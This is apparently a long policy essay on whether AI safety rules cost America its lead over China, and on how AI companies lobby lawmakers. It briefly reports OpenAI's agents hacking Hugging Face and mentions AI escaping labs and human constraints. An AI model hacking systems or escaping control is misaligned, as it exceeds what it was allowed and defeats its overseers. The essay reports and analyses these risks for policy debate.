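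The blogger Scott Alexander describes China's AI strategy as "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts models one or two years behind America's and tries to win by putting them into factories, drones and robots sooner. Alexander argues that a government that expected superintelligence would not be so relaxed about such a lag.

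Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

The release of open Chinese models may be a way of competing. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes it as a strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. The report compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove.

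China is therefore racing, but the clearest evidence is of a race for AI adoption. This is close to what Sacks means by winning, but different from the race Amodei fears, which is to build powerful AI first.

The difference affects which rules the race argument can be used against. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required schools, hospitals and employers that use AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and to let people appeal the decisions. Alexander thinks such a law could frighten small organisations away from AI and so slow adoption, the part of the race China hopes to win. A rule that makes six or seven frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would hardly affect a hospital. Alexander sympathises with the AI safety movement, so this conclusion suits him, but it follows from China's published plans.

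His claim that Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence looks weaker than it did in 2025. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to want limits on both countries, but they also have a reason to develop superintelligence first if they think America won't stop. The essay is not a policy, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements because its deliberations are secret.

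### How far ahead the United States is

The American government estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones by giving both the same tests. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the most advanced American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

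chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4 came out at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the same scale, if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and because some of the questions were not public, so developers could not easily train models on them.

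The newest official comparison of overall ability, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. CAISI did not use this result to estimate how far China is behind the United States.

The gap was smaller in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the two leading open models, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Clark (2026) reported the result in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*. He co-founded Anthropic, which uses the narrowing gap to argue for export controls, but the institute made the measurement.

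A week after CAISI's July report, a Beijing company called Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking, at 40% lower cost, and suggested that America's lead had collapsed. That ranking, Arena, is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Government testers then gave Kimi K3 harder tasks and found that the best American models still led in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

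Many estimates give the gap as a percentage, which can make it look much smaller than it is. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Abiri likewise cites a fall in the best American model's lead in Arena from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But the size of such a gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were less than two points apart on a set of school competition problems, because both solved nearly all of them. On a private test of rewriting software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

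The size of the gap in months is also uncertain. CAISI compares models that companies have released or let it test, and the best ones may still be unreleased. In August, for example, OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Chinese developers may have unreleased models as well. The gap could also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

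The race argument is right that a lead of roughly six months is small. But the lead is small because Chinese developers copy American models, and being ahead is worth less when rivals can copy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation by three Chinese developers. The House committee likewise concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Copying can keep a developer close behind the leader but cannot put it far ahead. If China did go ahead, American developers could copy in turn. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods, helped by the fact that DeepSeek had published the model.

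### What a safety rule costs in time

Most estimates of what regulation costs are in money. To compare them with a lead in months, suppose that the computing power a developer can afford grows 2.5-fold a year. If a rule makes training more expensive by a fraction c, the developer has to wait until its computing power has grown by the same fraction before it can train a model of the size it had planned:

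delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + c) / ln(2.5)

| Increase in the cost of training | Delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 2% |
| 2% | 8 days | 4% |
| 10% | 38 days | 21% |
| 58% | 6 months | all of it |

The delay does not grow from year to year. A developer that always pays 1% more stays about four days behind where it would have been.

The formula assumes that computing power grows steadily and determines how good a model is, and that the rule raises costs without stopping any work. It also assumes that investors and researchers don't leave because of the rule, and that Chinese developers face no similar cost. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, a 10% increase in costs would cause a delay of 86 days.

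Alexander estimated the cost of actual proposals, starting with disclosure and testing laws such as California's and New York's. He estimated that two non-profits that did similar testing spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion it would spend to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for requirements that might come next, such as outside audits and technology that reports where chips are.

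By his count, America had ten times as much computing power as China, so an extra 2% would reduce the largest model it could train from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one or two years, so the reduction would shorten that lead by three to six days, compared with eight days using the formula above.

These are one blogger's rough figures, but the rules would have to cost nearly 30 times as much as he estimates to use up a six-month lead. Alexander also considers the bigger worry, which is that many rules could add up. If legislators passed ten rules that each raised the cost of training by 10%, training would cost 2.6 times as much, and the delay would be just over a year.

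Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. He notes that start-ups in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision got to market 40% faster than through the regulator's usual process, and that California's demand for zero-emission cars helped to create Tesla. These cases show that regulation need not be slow, but they are weak evidence about AI because the British start-ups had applied to join the scheme and Tesla sold the product that the rule favoured. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites an estimate that America's 2010 banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

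### Waiting for approval

Sacks objects mainly to the delay, which the 1% cost doesn't include. Even a cheap test can delay a model by four months if there is a queue for it.

China's experience gives this worry some support. Since August 2023 Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months, as long as the whole American lead, while officials assessed it. According to Abiri, later approvals were quicker, and most leading models passed within weeks once officials had standardised the paperwork. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

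The same history shows that Chinese developers wait for approval too, which Sacks leaves out of his comparison. Kahn makes a similar point about China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which are stricter than America's. But the Chinese assessments also check that a chatbot respects "core socialist values". They do not suggest that China would copy Amodei's proposed tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Sacks may be right that it would not adopt the same constraints.

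A legislature can limit the wait for approval by giving the agency enough staff and a deadline. The median review of a new drug in America took 26.6 months before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and has taken about 9.9 months in recent years. Even 9.9 months would be far too long for AI, so a licensing law with no deadline would deserve Sacks's criticism.

The harm a queue does also depends on whether it delays a model's release or its development. If approval takes 60 days, customers get each model 60 days later, and the American lead in released models shrinks from six months to four. But the developer can keep training the next model during the wait, so the delay does not grow with each model. Chinese developers that learn from American models through distillation would also have to wait, which would restore some of the gap. The law could spare the armed forces the wait by exempting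 models built for national security, as Kahn notes, though he thinks such an exemption would probably be a bad idea.

The developer would lose two months of sales from each new model, leaving it less money for its next chips. Hospitals and banks would also wait longer for a model that could help them find flaws in their software. These are real drawbacks, but they affect the next model only indirectly.

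A rule that delays development is a heavier burden than tests and disclosure. AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, so requiring companies to get approval before using a model internally would slow the development of later models. Amodei's "speed limits" on self-improvement would slow development on purpose. The small burden of tests and disclosure therefore doesn't justify a speed limit, which could use up America's whole lead if only America imposed one.

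Accidents also cause delays. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. Stopping all training for two weeks would be equivalent to a 3.6% increase in a company's costs, which is more than Alexander's estimate for all the rules he considered. Nobody knows whether a testing law would have prevented the breach, but if it prevented even a few such accidents, it might leave American developers further ahead.

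### What a Chinese lead would mean

Amodei has long feared that China could get ahead. In 2023 he told the Senate that a pause in American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He worries that a government that already censors and watches its citizens could gain AI far better than anyone else's at surveillance, hacking and weapons design. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make such a dictatorship permanent.

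Self-improving AI is the strongest reason to think that a few months could matter so much, because a lead that normally matters little could become decisive when progress is very fast. If AI doubled in ability every year, a six-month lead would make the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubled every two months, the same lead would make it eight times as capable.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that the race has no finish line. Weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, and knowledge about AI spreads faster than most. OpenAI disclosed little about the method behind its first "reasoning" model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. To win the race for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy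 its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson suggest that politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, while AI research spreads more easily, through papers, products and people who change jobs. They also expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They may be right, but they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. Their case depends on the shortages arriving before the leader pulls far ahead.

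They also doubt that even a very advanced AI could disarm China, because many of its nuclear weapons are not on any network an attacker could reach. Other analysts quoted by Rendall and his colleagues worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that no missile could penetrate. Nobody can settle this now, but what governments believe may matter more for deterrence than what is possible, since a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act first.

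Rendall and his colleagues see three dangers in a race. First, the United States could lose. Second, the race could cause a war, perhaps over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. They think an attack on data centres is unlikely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 to stop a shift in the balance of power. Third, both countries could lose control of what they build, because racing takes time and money away from safety research. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

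People who make the race argument usually count only the harm of a Chinese victory, but a fair comparison must also include the harm of losing control of AI. If losing control would be twice as bad as a lasting Chinese lead, a rule that lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth having unless it raises the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by more than two points. A rise that large is hard to believe for a rule that delays American development by four days, but quite plausible for one that stops it for a year while China continues.

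Aschenbrenner gave a subtler reason to stay ahead. A country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe at the critical moment, but a country level with its rival cannot risk doing so. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly for this to happen, or that an American government would choose to slow down when the time came. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a refusal to regulate, because using a lead to make AI safe would require America to slow down at some point.

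### The race as a game

Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but the comparison so far has treated China's behaviour as fixed. A simple game shows how the two countries' choices interact. Each government chooses to be cautious or to race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the country whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
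|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Both countries do better if both are cautious (a payoff of 4 each) than if both race (2 each). A country does worst if it is cautious while the other races. The payoff from racing while the other is cautious is disputed.

If a country gets 5 when it alone races, racing is always its better choice. Racing gives it 5 instead of 4 if its rival is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race, and each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and supporters of the race argument usually have something like it in mind.

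If racing alone is worth only 3, the best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival is cautious. Caution is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be greater than two thirds.

The payoff from racing alone depends largely on whether the winner would stay in control of its AI. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control and 0 if it does not. A 20% chance of losing control lowers the average payoff to 4, which is enough that racing no longer beats caution against a rival that is certain to be cautious. A 40% chance lowers it to 3. People who disagree about the size of this danger will therefore assign different payoffs to racing, and may disagree about whether to race China even if they agree on every fact about China.

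In the version of the game where racing against a cautious rival has a payoff of 3, talk of a race can cause one. Suppose American leaders think there is an 80% chance that China will be cautious. The expected payoff is 3.2 for caution and 2.8 for racing, so they are cautious. Then a series of speeches and company submissions persuades them that the chance is only 60%. The expected payoff is now 2.4 for caution and 2.6 for racing, so they race. Chinese leaders, who may have been quite willing to hold back, see this and race too, as the speeches said they would, even if that was wrong when the speeches were given.

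Talk of superintelligence can also change how officials judge the payoffs. An official who hears that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world may come to think that racing alone has a payoff of 5, and then no amount of trust is enough to prevent a race. Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true in this way a "hyperstition". Rendall and his colleagues fear the same result, because they think only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence so far and China may feel forced to join.

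No one has shown that this has happened. China already had ambitious AI plans in 2017, before American companies talked much about AGI, and export controls probably alarmed Beijing more than any speech did. The game shows that race talk could do this kind of damage, and that the damage would later look like proof that the speakers had been right.

Real governments also choose more than once. If racing alone is worth 5 but the contest goes on, each country can promise to be cautious as long as the other is, and to race forever after one betrayal. A country that betrays the other gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If each round has at least a one in three chance of leading to another, a country does at least as well by keeping the promise. So if Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, cooperation is possible even in the harsher version of the game.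 But if superintelligence ends the contest, a country that cheats in the last round can't be punished in a later one.

In the game, each country chooses between racing and seriously holding back. A country that makes its companies test their models at a cost of 1% is still racing in every way that matters to its rival, so its payoff does not drop from 2 to 0. Much of the race argument's force comes from treating a modest safety law as a decision to stop while the rival continues.

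### Agreements and other ways to protect the lead

In the game, the case for a real slowdown depends mainly on how likely the rival is to be cautious, and inspections could raise that likelihood. But inspections are hard to design. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or streaming films. Rendall and his colleagues, who favour cooperation, accept that states may refuse the monitoring required. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so even a well-enforced treaty might only delay it.

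The diplomatic record is also discouraging. Abiri observes that the only firm commitment in the declaration signed by Britain, China, the United States and others at the first AI safety summit in 2023 was to meet again. He blames the race itself, because each power fears that limits will restrict it more than its rival.

During Trump's 2026 summit in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. He added that this was possible only because America was ahead. The same year, OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had stressed the electron gap, proposed a system of global governance that China might join. By September both governments were expressing concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If Bessent is right that a lead helps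 America get an agreement, that is a good reason to protect the lead but not to reject agreements.

America can also protect its lead without weakening safety rules. Alexander thinks export controls matter far more to that lead than safety rules do. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to about ten times, and one plan to sell China advanced chips would reduce it to about two. He expects safety rules to reduce it only from ten to 9.8. On the logarithmic scale of the delay formula, the fall from ten to two is about 80 times as large.

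Sacks has warned that an approval agency would handicap America, yet in the White House he worked to loosen the limits on chip sales. These positions are consistent if winning the race means selling American technology to the world, but hard to reconcile if it means having better AI than China. Alexander may overrate the limits, since Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the limits had reduced innovation. But if this suggests that computing power matters little, then a 1% increase in its cost would matter even less.

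Some safety rules would directly help protect the US lead over China. California's law makes large developers describe how they secure their unreleased models against theft, and that security matters as much for stopping Chinese spies as for stopping an AI from escaping. Technology that reports a chip's location would help enforce a treaty and, in the meantime, help catch chip smugglers. Amodei's position depends on such measures. He fears a Chinese lead as much as anyone in the industry, but he still wants the government to test models and limit how fast AI improves itself, because he expects chip controls to keep China far enough behind.

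Rendall and his colleagues also propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control, which would need no inspections and very little trust. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Soviet Union was an enemy, but an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Similarly, an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be no safer for Americans than one from a laboratory in California. However, some research on controlling AI also makes it more useful, so governments would have to decide which methods they could safely share.

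## How company arguments reach lawmakers

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure in dollars, but AI companies also reach lawmakers through elections, hearings, written comments, advertising, research, and people who move between companies and government. All of these channels leave public records, though incomplete ones.

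| Channel | What passes through it | Public record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Arguments, draft wording, introductions | Quarterly reports of cost, subjects and lobbyists | What the lobbyist said |
| Election spending | Help for a candidate, or a threat to one | Super PACs' filings | Donors to groups that need not name them |
| Testimony | Arguments, and answers to questions | Transcripts and recordings | Private talks before and after |
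| Written comments | Proposals and evidence | Agencies' online dockets | Which comments changed an official's mind |
| Advertising | Short messages to voters | Online ad libraries, broadcasters' files | Often, who funds the sponsor |
| Funded research | Findings, and experts to quote | Funding statements | Studies that never found a funder |
| Staff moves | Knowledge, contacts, shared assumptions | Job histories, financial disclosures | What advice the person gave |

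### Registered lobbying

Federal law requires regular reports on who lobbied, for whom, on what subjects and at what cost. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts total lobbying spending for 2025 at $5.33 billion, 16% more than in 2024. Meta accounted for about 0.5% of that. A company's own report should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts some money twice.

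The table below shows how five companies' lobbying spending changed over nine months. The 2025 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and the other 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's 2026 figure comes from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2026 figures for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the Financial Times' half-year totals, as given in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, minus the first-quarter figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

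| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | about $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | less than Anthropic |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | about $1.9 million |
| OpenAI | $0.9 million | about $1.2 million |

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic nearly doubled its lobbying spending and passed Nvidia. Meta and Google hardly changed theirs, though they still spent far more. In 2025, Google's parent company spent $13.1 million and OpenAI spent roughly $3 million. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million.

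In that quarter OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. That growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, but Axios' figures for that quarter add up to $3.8 million. Because the two sources' totals differ, the growth is more reliable than the dollar amount.

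POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. By Issue One's count, Google's parent, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies, although the companies often want different things. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

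These figures don't measure how much companies spent on arguments about superintelligence or China. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and digital taxes, and its reports don't divide the spending by argument. The amounts are also very small for companies of this size. Anthropic's $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 was about one dollar for every $4,600 of its revenue. A company growing as quickly as Anthropic would probably hire more lobbyists whatever it believed about AI.

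### What the companies say in private

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 anonymous interviews with people who work on AI policy, held in January and February 2024 to learn what companies tell policymakers in private. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, most of them American. The researchers did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

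Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and briefings, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own models came up in 9. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else in the room.

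Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that America could win an "AI arms race" with China. They cite one interview, with grantmakers at a foundation, and one news article. That is reasonable evidence that companies were using the race argument in private by early 2024, but weak evidence of how often they did so or who believed them.

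The interviews only weakly support the idea that companies seek regulation to hold back competitors. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their rivals, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. But the former staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to bear the same costs.

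Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues chose them partly by convenience, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers, so the counts are only a rough guide to what informed outsiders worried about. Some of those outsiders had their own interests, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, which received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation with links to Anthropic.

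### Money in the 2026 midterms

Donations and gifts were described as an important channel in only four of the 17 interviews in early 2024. Donations became important with Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman launched in August 2025. By the end of September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Dark-money groups spend on elections without naming their donors. The center, which wants stricter rules on political money, says the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections to resist regulation.

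The super PAC Leading the Future raised over $100 million, according to Transformer. Its stated purpose includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to support state candidates who agree with the company.

The $180 million also includes money from supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That was more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants AI companies to be more accountable, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donations show that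 he exaggerated, though opponents of regulation did have considerably more money.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Groups linked to Anthropic supported Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models, with a $10 million effort that included $3 million from Public First Action. Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

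Anthropic's side lost, but the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's money decided the race. Both sides spent heavily, and Lasher had a long career in New York politics and had once worked for the district's retiring congressman. Voters may also have cared very little about AI. Public First Action had kept most of its money in reserve as late as September. Its other spending was much smaller, such as a roughly $100,000 advertisement for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who had called for government oversight of AI.

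Campaign spending can influence lawmakers even when it doesn't change who wins. A legislator who watched Bores lose may decide that sponsoring an AI bill isn't worth a year of hostile advertising. Announcing plans to spend may be enough. In 2023, before Leading the Future existed, Andreessen Horowitz said it would support "like-minded candidates", and one of the experts Wei interviewed said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Campaign filings don't record the bills that legislators decide not to write, so nobody can use them to measure this caution.

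Companies and their leaders also gave to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally. OpenAI's lobbying spending did not reach $1 million in a single quarter until 2026. The gifts came too late to affect the election, so donors presumably wanted goodwill or access, or feared being the only ones who didn't give.

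### The American Edge Project's advertisements

In 2025 the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements on Facebook and television warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge", Transformer reported. The group's head, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead.

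An advertisement can influence lawmakers directly or through voters who see it and contact them. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to contact their representatives about the state's AI safety bill. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Viewers can't tell from the American Edge Project's name who pays for it. A voter might discount a warning about China from Meta, which would have to comply with the state laws in question, but take the same warning more seriously from a group that sounds like a patriotic association. Federal lobbying totals generally leave out advertising aimed at the public, so Meta's $26.29 million probably understates what it spent to influence policy that year.

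Facebook's advertising library publishes rough figures for what political advertisers spend and how many people see each advertisement. These figures can't show whether anyone who saw the warning about China called a senator, or whether a call changed the senator's vote.

### Testimony

Hearings are the only channel where the public can watch companies and lawmakers talk to each other. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one at which Altman proposed a licensing agency. Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes, and three recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

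AI nationalism is the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests, and that holding them back would therefore be un-American. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and praised America's market-driven one. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets.

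Leach argues that senators took up this view after industry witnesses set it out, but the examples don't establish that order, because Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons may have got the idea from companies elsewhere, but he could as easily have got it from other politicians, who had been talking about competition with China for years.

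The claims about AI's benefits are better evidence of influence. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He gave the same two examples in the same order, without Altman's qualification. Still, these are common examples when people praise a new technology, so Blumenthal may not have taken them from Altman.

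Blumenthal also thought a pause in AI development wouldn't happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a pause. He had heard the opposing view and rejected it, possibly because he thought a pause was unrealistic rather than because a company had persuaded him.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. He counts 21 witnesses when describing his method but later says that ten of sixteen represented industry; ten of 21 would be slightly less than half. Industry witnesses were prominent, but the subcommittee also heard from academics, news organisations, a state election official and former employees who criticised the companies. Thematic analysis is good at showing which ideas witnesses and senators shared, but much weaker at showing who gave an idea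 to whom.

### Written comments

When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for ideas, anyone can submit a written comment, as OpenAI did to the White House in 2025. Some scholars fear that companies use such comments for "information capture", overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They removed mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to extract every source cited in these comments and checked the model's accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

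Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than any other kind of organisation, with about four sources in a comment of typical length. Comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources, and those from universities cited about eight times as many research articles as those from businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations and using their own comments to state their requests.

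Other kinds of organisation also cited their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of these self-citations, thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, though, nearly two thirds of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

The study is good evidence against the fear that businesses overwhelm regulators with references. It is less informative about frontier developers, because its business category includes companies of every kind. A citation count also misses much of what makes a comment persuasive. A frontier developer can warn that China will win, or describe what its unreleased models do, without citing anything, and officials may value such a description more than a long bibliography.

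Tran and colleagues don't measure whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the requests never led to a rule. Research on this question in other fields has had mixed results. Some studies found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject to show a court that they considered them.

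### Funded research and placed staff

A company can influence research without dictating the findings by giving money, computing power or a seat on an advisory board to academics who already agree with it. The former congressional staffer told Wei that companies do this with people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". Those academics then publish more and get invited to Washington more often than others.

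Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also fund people and organisations that influence policy. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations whose people and ideas influenced the Biden administration's approach to China. It also funded the Horizon fellowships, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Biden was president. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Transformer.

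The fellowships deserve the same suspicion as staff provided by a company. Congressional offices have few people who understand AI, so one fellow can strongly influence what an office treats as urgent. A foundation can favour its own view of the dangers through its choice of which fellowships to fund, without giving anyone instructions. The best defence of both the fellowships and company-funded technical staff is that Congress needs the expertise and won't pay for it. A foundation has no shares that rise when a bill fails, but it can still be wrong or partisan, and this one had ties to a company with a lot at stake.

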